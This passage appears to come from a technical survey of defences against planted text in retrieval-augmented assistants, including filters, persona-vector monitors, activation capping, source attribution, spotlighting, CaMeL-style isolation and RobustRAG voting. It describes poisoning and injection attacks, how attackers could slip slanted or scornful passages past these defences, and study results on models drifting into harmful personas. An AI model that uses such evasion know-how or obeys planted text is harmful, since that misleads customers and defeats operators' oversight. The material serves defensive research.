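| Planted passages per question | Places held by planted text, no filter | Places held by planted text, BiasDef | Places held by relevant genuine pages, BiasDef |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 56% |
| 1 | 19–20% | 4% | 58–60% |
| 5 | 92–93% | 19% | 48% |
| 10 | 97–98% | 20% | 49% |

With the filter, a single planted passage still reached the model for about one question in five, compared with nearly every question without it. The bias in the answers fell by a factor of 5.1 to 8.6 across three models. It fell by a factor of 4.9 on HotpotQA and only 2.5 on a set of Reddit discussions. The filter added about half a second per question.

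BiasDef discards genuine pages even when nobody is attacking. It always picks a cut-off and removes whatever lies above it, so the share of relevant genuine pages dropped from 64 to 56 per cent with no planted text. Because it always removes something, it can't be used to tell whether an attack is happening. It might also remove accurate articles because they agree with each other. If the five articles that best match a question all correctly report that version 4 of a backup tool corrupts files, they look much like a coordinated attack.

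Wu and Saxena prove that the rule makes no errors if every planted passage is more similar to the question than every genuine one. More errors become possible as the two groups overlap more in similarity. They argue that an attacker could get a strong slant past the filter only by knowing the genuine passages, which they assume the attacker cannot see. But anyone can read a help collection that the company publishes for its customers, so the outsider could write passages that rank among the genuine ones instead of above them.

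A planted character is harder for this filter to detect than a slant. BiasDef needs an axis of disagreement for each question, and for a question about moving a program to a new laptop, that axis might be using a cable versus using the cloud. A scornful conversation that recommends the cable would be grouped with the honest articles that also recommend it. The 20 planted articles share their scorn, but the filter handles one question at a time and never compares them. The company could build an axis from scornful and respectful versions of the same articles, but it would have to guess in advance which character had been planted.

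### Directions inside the model

As a model processes text, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, called an activation. Researchers have found that some character traits correspond to directions in the space of these numbers. *Persona Vectors* (2025), by Chen, Arditi and colleagues, is the standard reference for the method, which *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) later applied to 53 traits. The researchers instruct a model to show a trait in one set of answers ($D^+$) and not to show it in another ($D^-$). They average the activations *h* over the tokens of each answer, and subtract one set's average from the other's:

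$$v = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} h(x)\ -\ \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} h(x)$$

The result, *v*, is the trait's persona vector. The monitor measures the trait in a new answer by projecting that answer's activation onto *v*, and a larger value means more of the trait. The help company could make a vector for contempt for caution by having its model answer a few dozen questions in a way that shows contempt for caution, and then again in a way that respects it.

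According to *Nautilus Compass* (2026), Chen, Arditi and colleagues used these readings to monitor traits while a model was running, to predict how fine-tuning would shift them and to flag training data likely to cause a shift. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes the vectors as changing a model's behaviour in almost all contexts. A monitor for value shifts needs that consistency, since it should give the same reading whether the customer asks about backups or smoke alarms.

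*The Assistant Axis* replaces the separate traits with one direction that measures how far a model has moved from its default character. The researchers had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost. In each role, the models answered 240 questions under five system prompts. The researchers used a judge model to remove answers that did not fit the role. The axis is the average activation of the default assistant minus the average over all roles.

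The researchers had other models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns to see what moves a model along this axis, with 100 conversations in each of four areas. The tested models stayed close to the default assistant in coding and writing, but drifted well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. Requests for practical instructions kept a model near the assistant end, while emotional confessions and demands that the model describe its own experience moved it away.

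The content of the latest user message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous answer. The model's position therefore seems to depend mostly on what the user has just asked, which makes it less likely that one planted passage will affect the rest of a session. In one example, a prompt made Qwen play a broker of inside information. After several ordinary requests for explanations, it had drifted back towards the assistant, and it then refused to help with a fake passport in half of the repeated runs.

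A low reading is only a rough warning of harm. The researchers gave a model a role and an innocent question, then asked it something harmful. The position of the first answer had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful second answers. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. A scornful assistant would probably produce a low reading, since sarcastic, petty and flippant are among the traits least like Llama's default, but one that plays down risks while staying calm and methodical might not.

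The probes may become less reliable as the persona changes. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that the same trait has a different direction depending on the persona the model has adopted. A vector extracted from the default assistant may therefore work worst after the persona has shifted, which is when the company most needs it. Users are another source of false alarms. *White-Box Monitoring for Personality Mirroring in Conversational AI* reports that, in 2,940 simulated conversations, Gemma 2 27B took on the user's personality without being instructed to. The resulting differences were 3.4 to 6.4 standard deviations, so an ironic customer could affect the probe readings in much the same way as a planted document.

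All these readings require access to the model's activations, which a company that rents a closed model doesn't have. *Nautilus Compass* proposes a substitute that compares each prompt with example texts describing known kinds of drift. It is designed for drift within a session and does not address outside attackers.

### Limiting the activation

A developer who can read a direction can also intervene on it. *The Assistant Axis* introduces activation capping, which stops a model from moving too far from the assistant end. If *v* is the axis, scaled to length one, and *τ* is the lowest reading allowed, the software replaces each activation *h* as follows:

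$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

If *τ* is 7, an activation with a reading of 9 stays as it is, because the minimum is zero. A reading of 4 gives a minimum of −3, so the software adds three units of *v* to bring the reading up to 7. The researchers set *τ* at the 25th percentile of the readings in their role-play data, which is about the average reading for default answers. They had to apply the cap at several layers at once (8 of 64 in Qwen and 16 of 80 in Llama).

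The cap reduced the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent on 1,100 prompts designed to get such answers by giving the model a persona. Scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, arithmetic and emotional intelligence did not fall, and a few rose slightly. Without a cap, the persona prompts had worked 65 to 89 per cent of the time across the three models, so roughly three in ten would still work with it. The 60 per cent figure is also somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the best of many settings using the same tests. The tests did not cover legitimate role-play requested by users, which a cap might well impair.

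The cap has not been tested against planted documents. The nearest evidence is a test in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, and it is discouraging. Liu and colleagues found a direction in GPT-OSS 20B that separated harmful text plus a request to follow it from the other combinations. On new questions, it did this better than all 100 random directions they tried. A direction found with financial advice also worked for sports. But when they pushed the model's activity back along the direction, the misalignment rate went from 20.3 per cent to 12.5, 12.5 and 18.8 per cent as they pushed harder. Random directions gave rates from 6 to 22 per cent. Pushing the other way should have raised the misalignment rate, but the rate fell to 9.4 per cent.

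Fine-tuned models respond much more clearly. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that in four open models, altering individual persona features could raise or lower the misalignment that training had produced. Perhaps fine-tuning strengthens a few features that researchers can then alter, while examples in the context act through many weaker ones. Liu and colleagues also tested only one direction at one layer of one model, so they may have chosen the wrong direction or layer.

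The direction in GPT-OSS could still be useful for an alarm, which needs only a reading that rises when the model misbehaves, whereas a cap has to act on something that causes the misbehaviour. But the researchers derived the direction from prompts that included a request to follow the text, so it might not register a planted document without such a request. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) give another reason for caution in *An Emergent Mirage*. They trained a Qwen model on bad financial advice, then good, then bad again. A sudden turn in the trained weights, which earlier research had linked to the onset of misalignment, appeared only in the first phase.

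### The same questions with and without the text

The most direct check is to test for a value shift on a copy of the session, as Ding and colleagues did. The tester asks the copy a fixed, unrelated question, then replaces the retrieved passages with ordinary ones of the same length and asks again. This works on closed models and does not require guessing how the attack operates inside the model.

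Smaller shifts take more answers to detect. If a share *p* of answers is misaligned, the chance of seeing at least one in *n* independent answers is $1-(1-p)^n$. The table uses the rates Liu and colleagues measured on Gemini with risky financial advice.

| How the harmful text appeared | Misaligned answers | Answers needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 30.6% | 9 |
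| Log of an assistant's replies | 3.9% | 76 |
| Documents to consult | 0.6% | 498 |

Asking 76 extra questions in every customer session would be too expensive. The help company could instead test each new article once, before adding it to the collection. Testing the outsider's 20 articles would require 1,520 short answers. This test would miss articles that shift the assistant only in combination, and a persona that appears only when the question has a particular format, as in Berczi and colleagues' experiment with tags.

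The choice of questions matters at least as much as their number. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, present EMERGE, a benchmark that replaces the single misalignment rate with separate measurements of eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination, sycophancy and dangerous content. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 data sets each and compared the results on 3,202 test items with the rate from the eight questions that most of this research uses. For each behaviour, they express the change from the rate before training, *r*, to the rate after it, *r′*, as a share of the room that was left for it to get worse:

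$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

A rise from 60 to 70 per cent therefore counts as 0.25, and a rise from zero to 10 per cent counts as 0.10.

The eight usual questions measured the overall size of the change fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.84. They were much worse at showing what had changed. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on those questions, 68 per cent differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the eight questions, yet discrimination rose by 0.18. Training on wrong mathematics also produced none, but deception rose by 0.31. A help company that asked only the usual questions could approve an article that had made its assistant deceptive.

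Domingues and colleagues studied fine-tuned models, so their figures do not apply directly to retrieved text. Their eight behaviours also do not include contempt for caution, so the company would have to write its own questions to test for it, on subjects such as smoke alarms and unread contracts, where a careless assistant's answers would reveal that attitude.

The measured rate can also depend on the judge. Domingues and colleagues cite earlier work in which the rate changed substantially when researchers scored identical answers with a different judge or threshold. They used two judges from different developers and averaged the changes each one measured. Liu and colleagues' result held up well under similar checks. For finance, the gap between demonstrations and documents grew from 30.0 to 34.4 points when they dropped the condition that answers be coherent. With a second judge model,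 misalignment was also higher after demonstrations than after documents.

A shift in the score can also reflect confusion rather than bad character. Ministral 3 14B had by far the largest average shift in EMERGE (0.565), but it also lost nearly seven points on tests of knowledge, arithmetic and instruction following. Differences in length can also mislead testers. Rao and colleagues at first found that about 40 examples of good advice realigned a misaligned model almost at once. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and the rapid recovery largely disappeared when the researchers matched the lengths. A tester who compares a planted conversation of 500 tokens with an installation guide of 2,000 could similarly mistake an effect of length for an effect of content.

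### Tracing an answer to its passage

Once the company knows that something is wrong, it has to find the passage responsible. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, present TRACE, a method for finding false answers that several planted passages promote together. It measures how strongly each token in a passage affects the model's readiness to begin a confident reply. If $x_i$ is the vector for token *i* and *y* is the phrase "Yes, the answer is:", the token's influence is

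$$\text{Influence}(x_i) = \left\lVert \nabla_{x_i} \log P(y \mid x_{1:n}) \right\rVert_2$$

The gradient, $\nabla$, measures how much the phrase's log-probability changes when the token's vector changes slightly, so a large value means the reply is sensitive to that token. TRACE takes the five most influential tokens in each of five retrieved passages, ignoring punctuation, common words and words from the question. It joins neighbouring tokens into phrases and keeps any phrase that appears in at least three or four of the passages. It then repeats the calculation with each phrase it kept in place of *y*. If the same influential words again appear across passages, TRACE raises an alarm.

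Suppose five planted articles all state that the office printer has a seven-year warranty. "Seven" would be influential in each, and TRACE would report both the attack and the answer it promotes. On PoisonedRAG's planted texts, TRACE detected 88 per cent of attacks at a balanced setting and raised false alarms on 13 per cent of clean questions. A stricter setting cut false alarms to 8 per cent. At the most sensitive setting, TRACE identified the attacker's answer about 90 per cent of the time on two test sets and over 70 per cent on the third. With most models, TRACE took about a second per question.

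Genuine passages also agree with one another, often because they are right. When Chen and colleagues tested 17 questions for which at least three clean passages supported the correct answer, the false alarm rate rose to 39 per cent. The method is also sensitive to small choices, such as whether to exclude punctuation. When they stopped excluding it, false alarms on ordinary clean questions rose to 73 per cent.

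TRACE would miss the scornful articles, because they promote no particular answer and may share no words. It may also miss a single planted passage, which is all the outsider who covers 20 topics supplies for each question. In principle, the company could use the assistant's odd reply as *y* and add up each passage's influence on it. Nobody appears to have tested this, and it too requires access to the inside of the model.

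A cruder approach, which works on any model, is to remove one passage at a time, ask the unrelated questions again and see when the misaligned answers stop. With five passages and 76 questions, that takes 380 answers. This approach can fail if several passages are planted, because the remaining ones may still cause the shift. Two pieces of bad financial advice affected Gemini as much as eight did, so removing one of three planted passages might change nothing. Testing each passage alone, beside ordinary articles, avoids that problem but misses passages that work only together.

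### How many alarms are real

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose planted text affects one session in 10,000, and a monitor catches 90 per cent of affected sessions while raising a false alarm in 1 per cent of the others. In a million sessions, 100 are affected and the monitor catches 90 of them. It also raises 9,999 false alarms in the other 999,900. The chance that a given alarm is real is

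$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.0001}{0.9 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.9999} \approx 0.0089$$

Fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. For half the alarms to be real, the monitor could raise a false alarm in only about one in 11,000 unaffected sessions. Chen and colleagues give the same warning about TRACE and recommend it only as a first screen. About one in 1,500 TRACE alarms would be real at its balanced setting with attacks this rare.

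A second monitor helps if its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's. If it has the same accuracy and checks the 10,089 alarms, it keeps 81 real ones and about 100 false ones, so nearly half of the remaining alarms are real. But two monitors that both react to tone would make the same mistakes, since an ironic customer could set off both.

The company can do better by counting alarms per article instead of investigating them one by one. Suppose 1,000 sessions have retrieved an article. If the article is harmless, the monitor should raise about ten alarms among them. If it is planted and shifts the assistant in 3.9 per cent of those sessions, the monitor should raise about 45, far more than chance would produce. The company could then read that one article rather than thousands of transcripts. It would have to compare the article with others on similar topics, though, because an article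 about refunds attracts angry customers, who may set off the alarm even if the article is harmless.

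## Labelling sources and isolating untrusted text

A company that can't be sure of finding every planted article can limit the effect of those its search step retrieves. It can label the text to show the model where the text came from. It can also isolate the text, so that the model that answers customers or takes actions never reads it in full. Developers designed almost all of these defences to stop prompt injection. A defence that makes commands harmless may do nothing about a planted conversation in which an assistant laughs at a customer who wants a backup, because that conversation contains no command.

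### Telling the model that the text is evidence

*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* contains the closest test of a label. Liu and colleagues put bad advice into a user message, along with a request for Gemini to continue the pattern. They made the request directly in one version and disguised it as coming from the system in another. In half of the runs, a real system message marked the block as untrusted evidence. The user message was identical in both halves.

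| Subject and attack | Misaligned answers without the system message | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Finance, direct request | 53.3% | 0% |
| Finance, false authority | 40.0% | 0% |
| Sports, direct request | 49.5% | 0% |
| Sports, false authority | 56.2% | 0% |

Each figure comes from 105 answers, so the true rate for each zero result could still be as high as 3.5 per cent. The label did not make Gemini ignore the documents. In a separate check, the model had to report a code that appeared only inside the untrusted block, alongside planted text meant to make it call the code invalid. With the system message, it reported the code correctly in all 64 attempts under every condition. Without the message, one of the attacks reduced that to 15 of 64.

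The result provides little evidence about text without commands, because every attack in the test contained one. It shows that Gemini follows a system message over a conflicting request in a user message. Documents without a request already misaligned fewer than 1 per cent of Gemini's answers, so the label had almost nothing to reduce. Demonstrations worked without a request, but Liu and colleagues did not test the system message on them. An application that pastes in old support tickets as examples of good replies could hardly use such a label, because the model is meant to imitate the tickets.

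The result is also not a general guarantee against commands. Liu and colleagues used fixed attacks on one model and describe the system message as a test of which message takes priority. An attacker who knows the defence can do better. *MINE* (2026) describes an attack on Llama 3.1 70B that plants two commands at opposite ends of a document and words them to fit its topic. The attack succeeded 61 and 80 per cent of the time against defences that add a reminder or an instruction to the prompt, and more than 97 per cent of the time in a long-context version of the test.

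Liu and colleagues also tagged the block as untrusted data. Without a system message to explain them, the tags seemed to weaken the claim of false authority, which worked 16.2 per cent of the time for finance and 13.3 per cent for sports. They hardly affected the direct request, which still worked 47.6 and 49.5 per cent of the time. With the system message, all four rates fell to zero again.

### Marking every word

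A label at the top of a long document is easy to lose sight of. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, proposed changing the untrusted text itself so that the model receives a reminder of its source throughout. They call the method spotlighting and describe three forms of it:

- Delimiting puts a special symbol before and after the text.
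- Datamarking replaces every space with an unusual character, so that each word carries the mark.
- Encoding converts the whole text into a code such as base64, which a capable model can read.

In each case, the system prompt explains the change and tells the model never to obey instructions in the marked text. Hines and colleagues at Microsoft tested this on 1,000 documents that each told the model to drop its task and reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5-Turbo summarised the documents without these defences, the attack succeeded about 60 per cent of the time. Delimiting roughly halved that rate, datamarking cut it to 3.1 per cent, and encoding cut it to zero. GPT-3.5-Turbo often misread the encoded text, though GPT-4 read it well. Datamarking did not lower GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores on four standard language tests.

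The method has proved weak against determined attackers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time against prompt-based defences of this kind, but that attacks tuned by a program to beat the defence got through. Human testers found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting. Researchers still use its simplest form, delimiting, as a baseline, for instance in *RAISED* (2026).

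Whether spotlighting would stop a planted character depends on why it works. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that inserting markers every eight characters worked mainly by breaking up the tokens in phrases that trigger injections. A conversation in which a character mocks caution has no such phrases to break up. *PARSE* (2026) makes a related objection, that spotlighting gives the model no useful signal when the planted text resembles the rest of the document.

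Berczi and colleagues' experiment gives one reason for more optimism, because tags around the facts about Hitler switched the persona on and off. If datamarking ties a planted character to marked text in the same way, the character might not appear in answers to a customer's unmarked question. But the experiment also included an equal number of normal, untagged answers, which a search result would not supply. Nobody appears to have tested datamarking on example conversations.

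### Training models to rank their sources

Developers also train models to give some messages priority over others, so that a user's request overrides a command in a tool result. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, class adversarial training as a heuristic defence, which offers some protection but no guarantee. *RAISED* uses self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs, to make agents more robust to injected commands.

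Training of this kind teaches a model what to do when two instructions conflict, but a planted conversation contains no instructions. The training might still help indirectly if the model learns to treat a tool result as someone else's words. Grok hardly ever continued reckless advice from tool results, as though it had learned this, but Liu and colleagues' tests don't show what in its training was responsible. A model that recognises speakers by style, as the four open models in Ye and colleagues' study did, could still mistake a transcript for its own if the style is convincing.

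### What a record of origin can show

A source label is only as reliable as the text's provenance, the record of where the text came from and who could have written it. A help company might require a signature on every article, have staff review each one, keep an edit history, or store articles from outsiders in a separate index.

A digital signature shows who published a text and that nobody has changed it since, but not whether the text is true, balanced or decent. The Hanover Institute's pages, for example, disclose the firm behind them, so a signature from that firm would be valid, and the outsider at the help company could sign all 20 planted articles with a genuine partner account.

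Human reviewers do check the content, but they may not see the text the model reads. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026) describes a Word document with a false security certification in hidden text. Word does not display it, but two common extraction programs pass it on as ordinary content. Programs that extract only the main body also drop footers and footnotes that a reviewer would see. In one example, the model summarised an equipment manual without its pressure limit. The help company's staff should therefore review the extracted passages rather than the original files.

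Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider the risk of injection low for a shop's customer-service chatbot that searches only internal documents, partly because the company could identify the employee who planted the text. They exclude product reviews from this assumption, and it does not hold for the help company's collection, which includes articles from customers and partners. An edit history would restore some accountability. If staff discover one planted article, they can look up its author and remove the other 19, unless the outsider used a different account for each. Staff could also see when a partner had rewritten an article that already ranked well, as attacks such as Topic-FlipRAG require.

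Separate indexes work only if the attacker cannot write to all of them. Pereira and colleagues found that a planted passage loses rank when the second database is clean, but regains nearly all of it when the attacker plants text in both. The company also has to combine the results carefully. If it always reserves one of the five places for an outsider's article, a planted passage has to beat only the other outsiders' articles, which is easier than beating the whole collection. Allowing at most one outsider's article, without reserving a place for it, is safer because the passage then has to compete with the whole collection.

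A system can also prefer sources with a good reputation. The survey *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) describes RAGRank, which includes a source's authority in the search score. This helps little when anyone can write on an authoritative site, as the planted text on Reddit showed. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) looks for contradictions between documents and keeps a large, consistent set, taking their reliability into account. A scornful conversation that gives correct instructions for moving a program contradicts none of the honest articles, so it would probably stay in the set.

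### Separating the reader from the planner

Designers who use isolation assume that planted text will sway the model that reads it, so they limit what that model can affect. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues state the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger any consequential action.

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, is the best-known system of this type. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it using the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder. A privileged model, the planner, sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that fetches the email, passes it to a second model, the quarantined reader, to extract the address, and sends the reminder. The quarantined reader sees the email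 but cannot use any tools.

In Willison's earlier design, an attacker could not change the plan but could still make the reader return the wrong address. CaMeL adds an interpreter that runs the program and tracks where each value came from. Since the address came from an email, the interpreter treats it as untrusted. A policy can then allow the message to go only to a known address, or require the user's approval first.

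This protects the assistant's actions, but a planted conversation is meant to change what the assistant says. Suppose the help company adopts CaMeL and a customer asks how to move the software to a new laptop. The planner writes a program that searches the articles, has the reader compose an answer from them and displays the answer. If a planted conversation makes the reader's answer scornful, the program shows that answer to the customer without breaking any policy.

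Published accounts of these defences make clear that they do not protect the tone or slant of an answer. Willison quotes the CaMeL paper as promising strong guarantees "against unintended actions and data exfiltration". Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that emails someone's schedule to their boss. Text planted in the calendar cannot add new steps, they write, but it could arbitrarily alter the body of the email. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) proves a theorem about an agent that loses its web access as soon as it reads an untrusted email. In the paper's example, the agent's summary repeats the email word for word. The proof would still hold if that email were a scornful conversation, which the user would then read in the summary.

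Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, criticise CaMeL for not inspecting the agent's final output. They propose scanning each response for override phrases, suspicious addresses and contradictions with the task. A response that scorns backups would pass the first two tests and probably the third.

Separation could still stop a value shift from spreading to later answers. In an ordinary chat, a planted passage about laptops may remain in the context when the customer asks about smoke alarms. In a CaMeL-style assistant, the planner never reads the passage, and a new reader handles the next question. The planner can display the reader's reply without taking it as input, so the scornful text stays out of the planner's history. The shift would then affect only answers for which the search step had just retrieved a planted passage. No published test has measured this, and the benefit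 disappears if the application gives each reader the whole conversation so that it can handle follow-up questions.

The design has drawbacks. According to Tallam and Miller, CaMeL completed 67 per cent of tasks on AgentDojo, a standard test of agents facing injected commands. Using response times for GPT-4, they also estimate that a request which makes the reader process ten emails could take more than ten seconds. They work for a company in the field and offer few measurements of their own. Willison worries more about the people involved, because somebody has to write and maintain the policies, and users who see too many requests for approval start to approve everything.

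### Answering from each passage separately

RobustRAG has the model answer the question separately from each retrieved passage, then combines the answers (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024, *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*). This limits how much any one passage can influence the final answer, so RobustRAG doesn't need to recognise a command.

For multiple-choice questions, the software takes a vote. If *k′* passages are planted, the attacker controls at most *k′* votes. The winner among the genuine passages is certain to win overall if

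$$v_1 - v_2 > k'$$

where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the genuine votes for the leading answer and the runner-up. With one planted passage among five, a genuine vote of three to one is safe, because the lead of two is greater than one. A vote of two to two is not.

For written answers, one method counts keywords. The software extracts the keywords from each separate answer and keeps those that appear in enough of them. The threshold is

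$$\mu = \min(\alpha n, \beta)$$

where *n* is the number of passages that produced an answer. The model then writes the final reply from the question and the surviving keywords alone. Xiang and colleagues used α = 0.2 and β = 3 for short answers, so with ten passages a keyword has to appear twice. The help company retrieves only five, which would lower the threshold to one and let every word of the planted passage's answer through. It would have to raise α to 0.4, the value that Xiang and colleagues used for longer texts, to require two appearances.

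With Mistral-7B on RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, this method gave correct answers 71 per cent of the time when there was no attack, compared with 69 per cent for ordinary RAG. For 38 per cent of the questions, Xiang and colleagues could prove that the answer would stay correct whatever an attacker wrote in one of the ten passages. When they tested PoisonedRAG's false passages, which contain no commands, the attacker's answer appeared 80 per cent of the time with ordinary RAG and 15 per cent with keyword counting. RobustRAG therefore stops some text without commands, at least when it promotes a false fact.

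Keyword counting should also block a planted character fairly well, since the model that writes the final reply never reads the passages. The count would keep "installer" and "licence key" but drop an insult that came from one planted passage. Xiang and colleagues' tests don't show this, because any short answer that contained the reference answer counted as correct, even with an insult attached. A list of keywords also loses information that a help company needs, such as the order of ten installation steps.

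The other method combines the answers while the model is writing them. At each step, the software adds up the probabilities that the separate runs give to each possible next token, and chooses the token with the highest total. A planted passage can add at most 1 to any total. In the simplest setting, the attacker cannot change the choice if

$$A - B > k'$$

where *A* and *B* are the totals of the two leading tokens over the genuine passages. Suppose there are nine genuine passages and one planted one. If the genuine passages give the name of the correct menu a total of 7.5 and its nearest rival 0.9, the planted passage can't change the choice. But if the model is choosing between advising a backup and merely mentioning one, the totals might be 4.3 and 3.9, and the planted passage could decide. The guarantee is therefore strongest for facts and weakest for emphasis and tone, where several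 wordings are acceptable.

Slanted articles are a harder case. Xiang and colleagues point out that no method of this kind can work unless useful genuine passages outnumber malicious ones, and their guarantee fell to zero when five of ten passages were planted. The guarantee fails sooner on contested questions, because genuine articles often disagree. If two of five passages on extended warranties are planted, the vote is safe only if the three genuine ones are unanimous. Yang and colleagues make a similar criticism of TrustRAG, a defence that groups passages by meaning and looks for outliers. Accurate one-sided documents can share the meaning of the honest ones and differ only in which side they take.

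RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG. Its ten separate answers don't take ten times as long because each run reads only one passage. Quality fell more in longer texts, with Mistral's short biographies dropping from 78.4 out of 100 to between 63.4 and 71.2. Xiang and colleagues studied only questions that a single passage can answer, so a question that needs two articles would have to be split up.

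### Passing on only the facts

The model that reads untrusted text can also return its findings in a form with fixed fields. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply this to a coding agent. A quarantined model reads outside documentation and converts it into a formal description of the available functions, with names of at most 30 characters, for example. The coding agent sees only that description. The form has no field for an example conversation or a command, so the defence does not depend on distinguishing the two, but the agent also loses every explanation and worked example in the documentation.

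The loss can be large. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) tested a system that passes on only the parsed data from each tool result and runs an additional check on it. The table compares this system with no defence and with the delimiting form of spotlighting.

| Model and defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
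|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B, none | 61.9% | 56.3% | 26.5% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, delimiting | 70.1% | 59.4% | 23.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, parsed data | 48.5% | 52.4% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, none | 49.5% | 35.1% | 22.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, delimiting | 50.5% | 35.2% | 13.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, parsed data | 28.9% | 26.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, none | 83.5% | 66.0% | 29.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, delimiting | 80.4% | 66.8% | 25.1% |
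| Qwen3-32B, parsed data | 45.4% | 47.4% | 0.1% |

Parsing nearly eliminated successful attacks, but it left Qwen completing only slightly more than half as many tasks even when there was no attack. Delimiting had little effect on task completion or attack success, except on Llama. Because the attacks were commands, these figures measure how much parsing reduces task completion, but not how well it removes a character planted through examples.

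A form can still carry a false or one-sided fact. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose a design for summarising product reviews in which a separate model reads each review and only ticks categories such as "good price" or "easy to use". A dishonest review can still get every box ticked, but they accept this because the reviewer could have achieved the same by writing a good review. For a help company, the equivalent would be an article that leads the model reading it to tick "no backup needed".

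### Limiting what enters memory

Saving a note is a consequential action because it can affect every later session. Under Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' principle, an agent that has read untrusted text should lose the ability to write to its memory, just as the agent in *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* loses its web access. An assistant that searches in almost every session could then save almost nothing.

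A milder rule would track where each note came from. Tallam and Miller suggest tagging every value that the system extracts from an uploaded file and keeping tagged values out of irreversible actions. The help company could apply this to memory by saving only what the customer typed. The tag would have to follow the text through summaries and rewritten notes, because Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues found with MemoryDojo that agents copy planted text into new notes. The company would lose useful notes, such as which article solved a customer's problem, unless it stored the article's number instead of its words.

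Such a rule would stop a planted character as well as a planted command, since it depends only on the text's source. It would fail if the customer pasted the planted text into the chat. Files that describe the agent's own character, such as OpenClaw's SOUL.md, need a stricter rule. A company could make such files read-only for the agent and have a person approve every change.

### What published tests count

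Developers' own studies of these defences mostly measure how often the model obeys injected commands. Microsoft's spotlighting test checked whether the model returned a keyword. *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a public challenge to attack an email assistant, combined spotlighting with a commercial injection detector, a judge model and a probe for changes in the model's task. An attack had to evade all of them at once. This is a demanding test of prompt injection, but an email that changed only the assistant's manner would not have counted as a successful attack.

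The same distinction matters when reading a system card, the report a developer publishes about a new model's abilities and risks. A low rate of successful prompt injections does not show that the model resists planted conversations, and neither does a good result on general alignment tests run without planted text in the context. To test for value shifts, a developer would have to give the model planted text without commands and then ask unrelated questions, as Liu and colleagues did when they compared documents with demonstrations.

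### The help company with several layers

Suppose staff wrote 8,000 of the help company's 10,000 genuine articles and outsiders wrote the other 2,000. The outsider's 20 planted articles bring the outside collection to 2,020. The company now adds its defences in layers.

When an outside article arrives, the software records the account that submitted it and extracts the text exactly as the model would see it. A quarantined reader then fills in a form for each passage, giving the product, the version and the steps, and it must choose the steps from a fixed list of actions. This happens once, on arrival, so it doesn't delay answers to customers. At four passages per article, it takes 8,080 calls to the model in total. Warnings and advice about backups can come only from staff articles.

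A customer asks how to move the program to a new laptop. The search step finds a planted conversation that ranks third, and the cap allows one outside passage among the five. The answering model receives four staff passages and, in place of the conversation, a form with instructions to install the program, sign in and copy the data folder. The form has no field for the conversation's insult to cautious customers or its advice to skip the backup, so both are left out. A system message tells the model to treat all five as evidence and never as examples of how to reply. By the time the customer asks about smoke alarms, the software has dropped the passages, and the memory holds only what the customer typed.

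The system message probably adds the least protection here, since documents that arrive as evidence rarely change a model's character anyway. The form provides most of the protection, and would do so even for a model that copied every conversation it read. If the company also shows the model old support tickets as examples, neither the form nor the message helps, because examples only work if the model sees the full text and has a reason to imitate it. In that case, the company has to rely on provenance, using only replies that its own staff wrote and reviewed.

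Some attacks would still succeed. A planted article could give the wrong version number or a step that doesn't work, and the form would pass the error on. Accurate but one-sided articles about extended warranties would also get through, although the cap limits them to one place in five. Chang and colleagues' tuned strings could still help these articles rank, and they report that the defences they tested did not keep planted text from being retrieved. An employee, or someone with an employee's password, could bypass the form by writing to the staff index.

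The main drawback of this protection would be lost detail. A customer's article explaining why a workaround succeeds on one unusual laptop would be reduced to a few steps, and answers on topics that only outsiders had covered would be less detailed. Staff could restore the detail by reading the extracted text of the most useful outside articles and moving them into the trusted index, but a tired reviewer could miss a problem in any article they moved.
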